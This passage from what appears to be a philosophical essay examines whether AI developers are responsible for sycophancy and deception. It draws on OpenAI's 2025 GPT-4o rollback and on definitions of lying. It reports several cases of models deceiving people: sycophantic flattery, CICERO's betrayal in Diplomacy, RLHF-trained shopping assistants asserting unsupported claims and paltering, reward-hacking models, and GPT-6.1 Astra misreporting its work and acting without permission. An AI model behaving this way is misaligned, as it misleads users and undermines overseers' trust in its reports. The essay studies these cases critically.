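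OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

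The good user results were weaker evidence than OpenAI took them to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that an update is much more sycophantic than the last version. Trial users like 80% of such updates, because people enjoy flattery, and they like 60% of the other updates. If users like this one, the chance that it is sycophantic becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

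The good result slightly raises the probability that the update is sycophantic. If testers felt uneasy about 70% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, their unease about this one would raise the probability further, to 54%. The exact figures do not matter much. When people are known to like flattery, their approval is not a reason to dismiss testers who suspect flattery, although it may still show that the update is better in other ways.

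### Where the newspaper's account differs

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Their account agrees with the company's on the basic sequence of events but differs on some points relevant to how much OpenAI knew.

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| What bothered the testers | A change in tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Over-the-top validation and eagerness to prolong conversations; staff set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
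| What favoured the launch | Good test results, and trial users who liked the model | Trial users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| What replaced the update | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | A version from March that was also sycophantic |

Both versions of what bothered the testers could be literally true, since a Slack channel is not a formal test report and someone who complains about gushing praise is complaining about tone. But the newspaper's version implies that OpenAI knew much more. Its sources are a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone and three employees who described the channel. The article places the channel before the launch decision but gives no date for it. OpenAI had better access to the facts, but it had a reason to describe them cautiously. The newspaper's version seems more plausible, because ordinary users recognized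 the flattery within two days and these testers specialized in that kind of behaviour.

OpenAI's account of return visits differs from the newspaper's mainly in emphasis. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its user trials measure, but does not mention return visits when it explains the launch. According to four employees, the winning candidate, known internally as HH, did better on daily returns. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Users may return for that reason, but they may also return because a chatbot flatters them, so a rise in return visits doesn't rule out sycophancy any better than a rise in approval does.

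The disagreement about the replacement matters most to the question of foresight. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's description could still be true, since GG may have been more balanced than HH and still too flattering.

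### Which state OpenAI was in

OpenAI knew of the risk in general terms. It had published the robot example in 2017 and written a rule against sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in this model.

There is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected the April update to increase this risk. Discussing the risk in GPT-4o is not the same as predicting the increase, and OpenAI says it expected the update to be fairly subtle. The model already in use had shown one sign of trouble. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI therefore had grounds for suspicion, but nobody has produced a document in which its staff predicted what HH would do.

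Accounts differ on whether staff had identified the problem before launch. The newspaper's sources say some staff had seen the sycophancy in HH and called it that, while OpenAI says they had noticed something they could not quite identify. OpenAI clearly knew of the problem after the launch, and by the time GG became the default again, its chief executive was describing recent versions as too sycophantic.

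The clearest evidence of foresight therefore concerns GG, which OpenAI continued to offer after acknowledging its flattery, rather than HH, which caused the scandal. OpenAI knew about flattery in general and had some reason to suspect it in HH, but had not checked for it systematically. The company can reply that it needed a model to go back to and was already working on fixes, which bears on whether it took enough precautions. Whether keeping a flattering model for its other merits makes the flattery a means to an end is a separate question.

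Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concern, which dated from 2020, was about training chatbots to keep people coming back. At the time, people were growing dependent on Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. Her remark supports the claim that OpenAI knew in general about a closely related danger, but it does not show that anyone foresaw what the April update would do.

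More evidence may emerge. Florida alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). In June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026).

### Choosing not to look

A courier who suspects that a parcel contains drugs may decide not to open it so that they can later say they did not know. This is called wilful ignorance. Most people would think the courier almost as bad as one who had looked, because the courier already suspected the truth, could easily have checked, and chose not to in order to have an excuse.

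OpenAI suspected sycophancy and could have tested for it fairly easily. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two collections of test questions that any developer can use. But there is no evidence that OpenAI avoided testing to give itself an excuse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was already working on tests for sycophancy when it released HH, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have little reason to do.

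The more likely explanation is that OpenAI put other things first. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Georgetown Law also notes, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that month. This is more ordinary than wilful ignorance, but it is not obviously a much better excuse. A company that tests less overall can miss a danger it has known about for years without anyone deciding to ignore it.

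A sycophancy test might also have missed the problem, as standard tests often did in the study by Williams and colleagues. Many tests check whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, and a model could pass them while still praising people excessively. This would be a good defence for a developer that had run the tests and found nothing, but it is weaker for one that ran none, particularly when the flattery was obvious enough for the public to notice over a weekend.

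It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible for what a reasonable check would have told it than only for what it knew. If ignorance were an excuse, the least careful developer would have the best one, and each new test would add to what a developer had to answer for. No developer can test for everything, so what counts as reasonable depends on how well others have documented the danger, how bad it would be and how much work the check takes. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that designers plant harmless flaws in a system and watch whether it exploits them, as a way to detect reward hacking. In 2025, the danger of sycophancy was well documented and checking for it took little work.

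OpenAI handled a later model differently, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model had become less lazy about finishing tasks, but it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission. The decision shows that a large developer can find dishonesty in a model before release and cancel the launch because of it. It does not show what OpenAI knew in 2025, and this dishonesty was of a different kind from flattery.

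### Scattered knowledge

So far, "OpenAI knew" has referred to what many different people knew. Researchers had studied emotional reliance on chatbots, the testers disliked HH's tone, the product managers were watching return visits, and Altman had read the emails from March. Perhaps nobody had put all this together, and in that case it is unclear whether the company foresaw the flattery.

Whether a company foresaw a problem should depend mainly on whether the information would have reached the decision-makers if the company had made a reasonable effort to pass it on. On this view, an organisation is responsible if it keeps its research on sycophancy apart from its release process. Treating the company as knowing everything any employee knows would ask too much, since a junior researcher's worry in a forgotten message would then count as the company's foresight. But if only the decision-makers'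 knowledge counted, managers could protect the company by making sure that bad news never reached them.

OpenAI's own account weakens this excuse. The company says it weighed the testers' unease against the good results, so the people who approved the launch had heard that something was wrong. They may not have heard the word "sycophancy", but they only had to ask the testers what exactly felt off. They also knew, or could easily have found out, that the company had a rule against sycophancy, that the update gave user approval more influence, and that the staff best able to judge the model's tone did not like the result.

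When knowledge is scattered across a company, individual employees have a better excuse than the company does. An engineer who added the thumbs-up signal after seeing it do well on its own may not have known what it would do alongside the other changes. The company can be responsible for the combined effect even if no employee foresaw it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias offered a more radical defence in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have enough control to change that. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine meets this condition because its engineers decided how the machine works. If the manufacturer explains this in a manual, an operator who follows the manual can take over the responsibility.

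A learning machine works out its own rules from experience, and often nobody can read them. Some machines also have to learn by trial and error, so they are bound to make mistakes. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer of such a machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, and that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. He argued that nobody else has the necessary control either, so society must give up these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

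This argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour, which could refer to particular outputs or to general tendencies. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would tell a particular user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, but it was much easier to predict that a model trained to please its users would flatter more of them. A water company that lets lead into the supply cannot tell which children will fall ill, but nobody thinks this makes it less responsible, because it knew what lead does and controlled the supply.

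Developers exercise control at the same level. They choose the reward signals, how much weight each one has and how hard to train, and these choices determine how common flattery will be, even though developers do not choose individual answers. They can also test a finished model before releasing it, and OpenAI withdrew HH in about a day. Matthias's argument applies better to a machine that keeps learning while its owner uses it and the manufacturer can no longer control it.

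Part of the argument still holds. Calculations by Shapira and colleagues showed that heavier training can reverse the effect of light training, so a developer who knows about the tendency may still badly misjudge its size. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked harmless before the company combined them. Models also learn tricks that nobody has described before. In the study by Williams and colleagues, for example, models talked users out of a trip to avoid complaints about a failed booking. Matthias's description roughly fits the first developer to encounter such a trick, but not later developers, who could have read about it. By 2023, developers had largely lost the excuse that they could not have foreseen flattery.

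Pleading unpredictability is also risky for a developer, because if it cannot tell what its model will do, it has no grounds for assuming that the harm will be small. When OpenAI released HH, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

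## Whether there can be dishonesty without an intention to deceive

By 2023 developers could foresee that their chatbots would tell some users false things because those users wanted to hear them. Whether that amounts to foreseeing dishonesty depends on the definition of dishonesty. Philosophers mostly discuss double effect with cases of killing, where the harm does not depend on intention. Civilians who die in a raid on a munitions factory are dead whatever the pilot intended. Deception, however, may by definition require an intention to deceive. If it does, a developer who did not intend to deceive has deceived no one, and there is no unintended deception for double effect to excuse.

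Even if the developer has not lied, the users' beliefs are just as false, and the developer must still justify its part in them. But whether it lied matters under the traditional version of the principle, which never permits a lie. Under that version, a flattering chatbot's usefulness can count in favor of releasing it only if the release misleads people without amounting to a lie.

### Lying

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something you believe to be false to someone else, intending them to believe it. Under this definition, a lie can turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies to his guards by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

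Many philosophers now reject the requirement that a liar intend to be believed. Thomas Carson's example is a witness who gives false evidence because he is afraid of the defendant. The case against the defendant is overwhelming, and the witness neither expects nor wants anyone to believe him, yet he seems to be lying. Carson (2010) concludes that lying depends on the speaker vouching for the truth of the statement. Jennifer Saul (2012) similarly holds that liars must believe they are in a setting where their words carry such a guarantee. Jennifer Lackey (2013) still ties lying to deception, but more loosely, and counts an intention to conceal information as enough. *Lying and Deception: A Happy Marriage* defends the older view that lying requires an intention to deceive, partly because some of the moral features of lying are hard to explain without it.

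Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition of lying (1977) is the most directly relevant to foresight. Under it, a liar asserts something he does not believe, in circumstances that he thinks justify the hearer in taking him at his word. He expects the hearer to be wrong about what he believes, but need not intend this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, strictly speaking, the deception in this definition "is foreseen and not intended". So under this well-known definition, a speaker who only foresaw the deception can still be lying.

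None of this makes the developer a liar. All these definitions require the liar to state something, and the developer does not tell any user that their business plan is brilliant, or even know that the model has said so. People can lie through machines, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine, but then they choose the words. A company that scripted its chatbot to say that a faulty product was safe would be lying in this way, but the foreseeing developer did not script the model's praise.

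### Deceiving

A person can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a suitcase to make a thief think the house will be empty, so the developer's silence does not rule out that it deceived someone. A person can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night.

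Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving has to be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes it is about C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan would say Steffi has deceived him, but Carson and Saul would not. Carson reserves the word "mislead" for cases like this.

But Steffi's mistake is an accident, unlike the developer's. Suppose instead that she notices the ambiguity as she speaks, realises that Paul will probably turn up to the wrong talk, and can't be bothered to add "David". She does not want him to be wrong. Whether we say she deceived or misled him, he has a legitimate complaint, and "I didn't intend it" is a poor answer. The developer is in a similar position, except that it may have had better reasons than laziness.

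Whether deceiving includes confirming a false belief matters more for chatbots than for people, because sycophancy often confirms a false belief that the user already has. If deceiving means giving someone a new false belief, this is not deception. Carson and others therefore include causing someone to persist in a false belief, which for Chisholm and Feehan means that the person would otherwise have given it up. In the earlier worked example, training raised the share of answers endorsing a false belief from 40% to 83%. The training therefore replaced a correction with an endorsement in 43 conversations out of 100, and the developer sustained the belief in those where the user would have accepted the correction.

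One of the encyclopedia's examples suggests that a developer can deceive people about things on which it has no opinion. Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson counts this as deception because Michael intentionally gave her a false belief that he did not hold. The developer likewise wants people to believe its chatbot, since few would pay for one they didn't believe, and it knows that some of the chatbot's answers are false, though not which ones.

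As it stands, this argument also applies to the publisher of an encyclopedia, who wants readers to believe it and knows that it must contain mistakes, yet nobody thinks that such publishers deceive their readers. The difference is that an encyclopedia's mistakes do not depend on who is reading it. If a publisher knew that each copy altered its entries to suit the owner's opinions, and sold it as an ordinary encyclopedia, most people would call that deceptive even if the publisher disliked the alterations. Similarly, the tendency of a model's errors to suit the user's opinions counts against the developer more than the number of errors does.

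### Equivocation and mental reservation

Catholic moralists faced a version of this problem centuries ago. They held that lying was always wrong, but also that a priest must not reveal what he had heard in confession, so they had to work out what he could say if someone asked him about it directly.

In strict mental reservation, the speaker finishes the sentence silently. For example, a priest says "I do not know" and silently adds "in any way that I may tell you". Pope Innocent XI condemned this in 1679, since it would make almost any falsehood permissible. Wide mental reservation, or equivocation, remained acceptable. In this form, the statement has a true meaning that the hearer could in principle work out from the words or the circumstances. In the traditional example, men pursuing Saint Athanasius along the Nile asked him, without recognising him, whether Athanasius was nearby. He replied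 that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on.

The justification for saying something true but misleading closely resembles the doctrine of double effect. The speaker aims to protect a secret, though he foresees that the hearer will draw the wrong conclusion. He also needs a grave reason, because otherwise nobody could rely on what anyone said.

Critics can fairly doubt that the misleading is only foreseen. The priest needs only to keep his questioner ignorant, which doesn't necessarily involve deception. But Athanasius seems to have intended his pursuers' mistake, because they might have searched the boat if they had merely remained uncertain.

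A developer could try to use the same defence if it prints a warning under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes. Like an equivocation, the warning gives users a way to find out the truth, and the developer can say that those who ignore it mislead themselves. But the doctrine protected secrets from people who had no right to know them. Someone who asks a chatbot to check their calculation has a right to be told if it is wrong, and the developer has no secret to protect, so even the moralists most willing to let a speaker mislead people would have had trouble excusing flattery.

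### Whether the model deceives

Unlike its developer, the model asserts a great deal. Whether it intends anything is much less clear. Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2023 that tries to settle the matter by looking only at behaviour, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied it to two small games. One agent deceives another about a claim if three things are true:

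1. The first agent intentionally causes the second agent's decision.
2. The second agent believes the claim, and it is false.
3. The first agent does not believe the claim.

An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour to bring about that outcome, so that it would have been willing to behave differently if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

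In the first game, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. It can defend or retreat. Its opponent sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak player. The player earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A weak player that honestly retreats provokes an attack and earns 1 point. If it defends, the opponent assumes it is strong, as most defenders are, and leaves it alone, so it earns 2. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak player would retreat and earn 3. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, so by this definition it deceives its opponent.

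This definition requires a player to intend the opponent's decision, not the opponent's belief. A player can therefore deceive even if the false belief is only a by-product of getting the decision it wants. This makes the formal version looser than the ordinary idea it is meant to capture, which Sahbane and colleagues describe as intentionally causing a false belief. It is arguably too loose. Suppose a shop fills its window with umbrellas to attract customers, and a passer-by who wrongly expects rain buys one. If the shop does not expect rain, it meets all three conditions, although it did nothing to cause the mistake. Requiring that the player caused the false belief would fix this.

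For a chatbot trained on ratings, the outcome to test is a good rating. If every answer were certain to receive the same rating, training would not push the model towards flattery. In that sense the flattery exists for the sake of the rating. But the training process, not the model, would respond to a change in the ratings. Once a developer releases the model and stops training it, the model will keep flattering people who never rate anything. The definition leaves open whether the intention belongs to the model, to the training process or to neither.

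Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the problem by not requiring an intention. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and they count sycophancy as an example. Some philosophers think that anything with sufficiently complex patterns of behaviour has beliefs and goals, while others deny that language models understand anything. Park and colleagues argue that both sides can accept their definition, because both can observe whether a system regularly leaves people with false beliefs.

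One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Meta trained it on a selection of truthful messages so that it would be "largely honest and helpful". In one game, CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany once England was convinced. Meta had tried to prevent this, so if CICERO deceived England, it did so without any intention on Meta's part.

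Other definitions are broader. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines deceptive behaviour as outputs that reliably mislead people or other AI systems. This includes outputs from a system that has merely learned an inaccurate picture of the world, and the paper lists biased feedback from raters among the causes. The definition may suit a safety inspector, who wants to find every source of false beliefs, but it counts honest mistakes as deception. Park and colleagues' definition excludes the mistakes of a system trained to be accurate.

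### Negligent falsehood

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods. The aim was a standard that regulators could apply without deciding what a model believes. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI at the time could do. The system's reason for making the statement is irrelevant.

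"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) considers requiring AI systems to be honest, meaning that they state only what they believe, instead of truthful. It gives several reasons for not relying on honesty alone. A developer could build a system so hard to interpret that nobody could tell what it believed. Training could also reward a system for believing convenient falsehoods, so that it passed every honesty test while misleading people. And a network of AI systems could produce a falsehood even if no identifiable part of it had said anything it did not believe. The paper compares such a network to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. We might still say that the company has lied, even though the spokesperson has not.

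By this standard, much sycophancy is negligent. A model that answers a question correctly when asked neutrally, but gives the wrong answer because the user suggested it, could clearly have done better. Evans and colleagues would hold a developer responsible for negligent falsehoods that result from building a system that does not robustly aim at the truth. They warned that training systems to maximise clicks could produce falsehoods optimised to influence people, perhaps without the developers knowing. But they listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among the ways to make models more truthful, provided that people judge whether answers are true.

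The standard deliberately leaves out true statements that mislead. Evans and colleagues hoped that users could deal with these by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. That might help a suspicious user, but someone who has just been told that their idea is brilliant has little reason to ask such questions.

| Account | The model repeats a user's mistake although it could have corrected it | The model misleads with a true statement | The model makes an honest mistake |
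|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues' formal definition | Deception, if the model intends to influence the user's decision | Deception, on the same condition | Not deception |
| Park and colleagues | Deception, if systematic | Deception, if systematic | Not deception, if training aimed at truth |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* | Deception, if it reliably misleads | Deception, if it reliably misleads | Deception, if it reliably misleads |
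| Evans and colleagues | Negligent falsehood | Not a negligent falsehood | Negligent only if AI at the time could have known better |

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as speech that is neither honest nor a lie. The bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he might not deceive us about the facts, or even intend to, but he necessarily tries to hide "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

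In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations, because the program cannot be concerned with truth and its designers built it to produce text that only appears to show such concern. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is any speech produced without regard for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that the difference depends on intentions. A model with no intentions could therefore still produce soft bullshit.

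Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, disagree about what models lack. They argue that a model has an "effective intent", shown by the outcomes it prioritises, and an "effective belief", shown by how it represents reality internally. This lets them measure how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability that the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A model that always says what it believes has an r of 1 and an index of 0. A model that always says the opposite has an r of −1 and also scores 0, because a consistent liar pays close attention to the truth. If the claims have nothing to do with the beliefs, the index is 1.

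In their main experiment, an AI assistant helped shoppers who could see only the prices of three products. The assistant had private information about whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. The product had the feature in a third of the 3,600 scenarios and lacked it in another third, and in the remaining third the information was missing. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded them for shoppers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often one of these models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

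| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Information missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, when the assistant said that the product had the feature, it had information confirming this 73% of the time. After training, this fell to 39%, not much better than the 33% that shoppers would get from an assistant that always said yes. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The assistant's estimates of what was true had not become correspondingly worse, so it had mostly stopped reporting them.

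Training increased both kinds of unsupported claim in the table, and they correspond to different kinds of dishonesty. Claiming a feature that the information rules out fits the usual definition of a lie, if the model has beliefs and intentions at all. Claiming a feature when the information is missing does not fit that definition, because the speaker has no belief either way. It does fit Carson's broader definition, which requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement.

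Paltering also became more common, and it did more damage. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form of misleading language reduced the value of what shoppers chose. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. A developer could therefore comply with a rule that covers only false statements while its model misled people with true ones.

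These numbers come from a bad case, because the assistant was rewarded for satisfying shoppers before they could discover whether it had been right. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the misleading forms of language increased by only about 8 to 10%. A language model identified those forms, and human judges given the same task agreed with each other only slightly. The measure of belief is also rough, since it uses the probability the model assigns to the first token of a multiple-choice answer. The change in the assistant's claims is more convincing, because it was very large and depends little on how one measures belief.

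The experiment is awkward for Hicks and colleagues. If language models were indifferent to truth by nature, one would not expect training to change the degree of their indifference so much. They could reply that following the truth is different from caring about it, just as a thermometer follows the temperature without caring about it. That seems right, but users are protected when a model's claims follow the truth, and the developer can control whether they do. In an earlier article on ChatGPT, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu also emphasized the people behind the model, but in a different way. They denied that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense and defined its bullshit by what its designers intended.

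### What the developer could be charged with

A developer that wants its users to hold false beliefs, and arranges for them to do so, deceives them on every account. A developer that only foresees the false beliefs deceives its users only if deception can be unintentional, as Chisholm and Feehan think. Their definition also covers allowing someone to keep a false belief, so it would include a developer that knows its model flatters people and does not tell them. A developer can also lie in the ordinary way when it speaks for itself, for example by calling its model balanced when it knows that the model is not.

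The foreseeing developer is better described as causing deception. A sales manager who pays staff only by commission, knowing that some of them will mislead customers to make a sale, causes customers to be deceived, even if the manager never speaks to a customer and would prefer the staff to be honest. The same charge against the developer depends on the model counting as a deceiver, which it does on Park and colleagues' account but may not on accounts that require an intention. If it does not count, the developer has still caused people to be misled. The developer may also bear more of the blame than the manager, because a salesperson can take some of it and a chatbot probably cannot.

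A charge of indifference concerns the developer's attitude to whether users are deceived. Whether that attitude is blameworthy is a separate question. Foresight alone does not prove indifference, since a surgeon can foresee a harm and care a great deal about it. The best evidence is what the developer would do differently if it learned that its answers were becoming less true. A company that tracks only whether users like the answers would not respond to such a decline, because it would never find out. OpenAI did more than that in April 2025. It rewarded correct answers and had a written rule against sycophancy, but it had no release test for sycophancy, so its process did not guarantee that a sharp rise in flattery would stop a launch.

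## Whether the dishonesty is a means or a side effect

The doctrine of double effect can help a developer who foresees the dishonesty only if users' false beliefs are a side effect of making a useful product, not the means by which the product succeeds. Regretting the harm doesn't make it a side effect, since people often regret the means they choose.

### Two tests for intention

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous to make money with unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. Both groups kill their customers, but only the gravediggers need the deaths for their plan to work. The merchants would still make their money if everyone survived. Foot nevertheless considers the merchants murderers, because earning a living cannot justify killing people,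 even if the killer doesn't intend the deaths. Similarly, a developer that shows its model's flattery is a side effect has met only one of the conditions of the doctrine of double effect.

The test needs careful wording. Suppose we ask a developer whether it would still have trained its chatbot on ratings if it had believed that no flattery would result. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, uses the two bombers to show that a question of this kind has three readings:

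- We change that one belief and nothing else. A developer that wants flattered users to come back still expects them to come back, so it would go ahead, as any other developer would.
- We also change everything the developer would infer from the new belief. If it thinks that successful training always produces some flattery, it would infer that the training had failed, so no developer would go ahead.
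- We leave the causes of the flattery alone, and remove only the flattery and whatever the flattery would have brought about. A developer that wanted a useful product still gets one, but a developer that wanted flattered users to come back does not.

Only the last reading distinguishes between the developers. Bennett accepts it as the best account of the two bombers' intentions, though he doubts that the difference matters morally.

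In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman explains intention by its role in planning. Someone who intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about, rejects other plans that would prevent it, and keeps adjusting their behaviour until it happens. Someone who merely foresees the effect does none of this. As *Contrastive Intentions* points out, a person who foresees that their action will kill a family, but does not intend it, never faces the problem of how to kill the family.

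Foot illustrates the adjusting with two cases. The driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man to avoid hitting five. If the man survives by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver does not jump out and hit him with a crowbar. But if a judge frames an innocent man to satisfy a mob and the man survives the hanging, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

Bratman's test suits companies well because a company's intentions can't be observed directly, but its records may show what it did when a measure of flattery went up or down.

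### Four developers

The helpfulness developer trains its chatbot on people's ratings because it wants useful answers. The developer would gladly switch to ratings unaffected by flattery if it could get them.

The retention developer trains its chatbot in the same way and gets two versions. One flatters people more, and they come back to it more often. The developer knows that they come back because of the flattery, and releases that version.

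The fraudulent developer sells phones. It trains a shopping assistant to tell customers that the cheapest phone is waterproof, which it is not.

The research developer also trains a model to deceive, but does so in a closed experiment to learn how to detect deception. No customer uses the model.

The foreseeing developer from the opening example could be either the helpfulness developer or the retention developer. The two would fare differently if users could suddenly spot every false or undeserved answer and disbelieved only those. The helpfulness developer would welcome this, because its users would get all the benefit without the harm. The retention developer would lose the visits that false praise had brought it, and the fraudulent developer would lose sales.

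| Developer | If nobody believed the false answers | If the model became more honest | Are users' false beliefs a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The product works better | It welcomes the change | No |
| Retention | It loses the extra visits | It goes back to the flattering version | Apparently yes |
| Fraudulent | It loses sales | It retrains the model to mislead | Yes |
| Research | The experiment usually still works | It retrains the model to deceive | No, unless the experiment has to fool people |

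The research developer intends its model to produce deceptive answers, but it need not intend anyone to believe them. When researchers call a model's sophistry "intended", they are describing the model's behaviour, and we cannot infer from this whether they wanted to mislead anybody. Some experiments have to fool their participants. The researchers then intend the false beliefs and cannot appeal to double effect, but they can point out that the participants agreed to take part. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls consent a "nullifier", something that cancels the usual objection to harming a person intentionally.

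The helpfulness developer's position is less secure than it appears in the table. Suppose it hires more careful raters. The chatbot flatters people less and is just as useful, but its average rating falls. If the developer goes back to the old raters to recover the higher rating, it is protecting the flattery, even if nobody at the company thinks of it that way. A developer that began by wanting usefulness can come to rely on flattery by trying to keep its ratings high.

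### Whether pleasing users is deceiving them

The retention developer benefits because the model flatters users, who enjoy the praise and come back. The developer can still deny that the deception is a means, arguing that it needs users to be pleased but doesn't need them to believe anything false. If their business plans really were brilliant, the same praise would be true and they would come back just as often.

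This is partly right. A friendly tone can bring people back without giving them false beliefs, and some users enjoy compliments they do not take seriously.

As a general defence, this is too broad, because the fraudulent developer could use it too. If the cheap phone turned out to be waterproof, the company would sell just as many. Swindlers need people to believe their claims, but they rarely need the claims to be false. A false belief can disappear because the person stops believing the claim or because the claim becomes true. The retention developer's defence relies on imagining that the praise is true, but the developer can only change what people believe about bad business plans, not make the plans good. Intending to deceive ordinarily means intending to get someone to believe a claim one knows to be false, even if one wishes it were true.

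Unlike the fraudulent developer, the retention developer does not know which of its model's statements are false, but this probably makes little difference. A dealer who mixes fake gold coins with real ones intends to cheat his customers, even if he doesn't know which of them will get the fakes.

The retention developer's flattering version gets its extra return visits from its false answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users are right in 60 of every 100 conversations, and both versions tell them so. In the other 40 the user is wrong, and the honest version corrects them while the flattering version agrees. If 70% of users come back after the model agrees with them and 50% come back after a correction, the honest version keeps 62 users and the flattering version keeps 70. All eight extra users come from conversations in which the user was wrong, so when the developer chooses the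 flattering version for its return visits, it is choosing the false answers.

In a real product, some of the extra visits would come from a warmer tone. The developer could measure how many by testing a third version that is equally warm but accurate. If users return to that version as often and the developer switches to it, the developer's defence was sincere. If the developer rejects it because fewer users return, the developer was relying on the inaccuracy as well as the warmth.

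A developer's intentions also depend on its beliefs. If return visits rise and the developer has no idea that flattery is the cause, it is not using flattery as a means, though it may be careless not to find out. A developer can also keep a flattering model for reasons unrelated to the flattery. When OpenAI went back to a flattering version of GPT-4o for its mathematics and coding, the flattery was a side effect because it contributed nothing to either.

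### The problem of closeness

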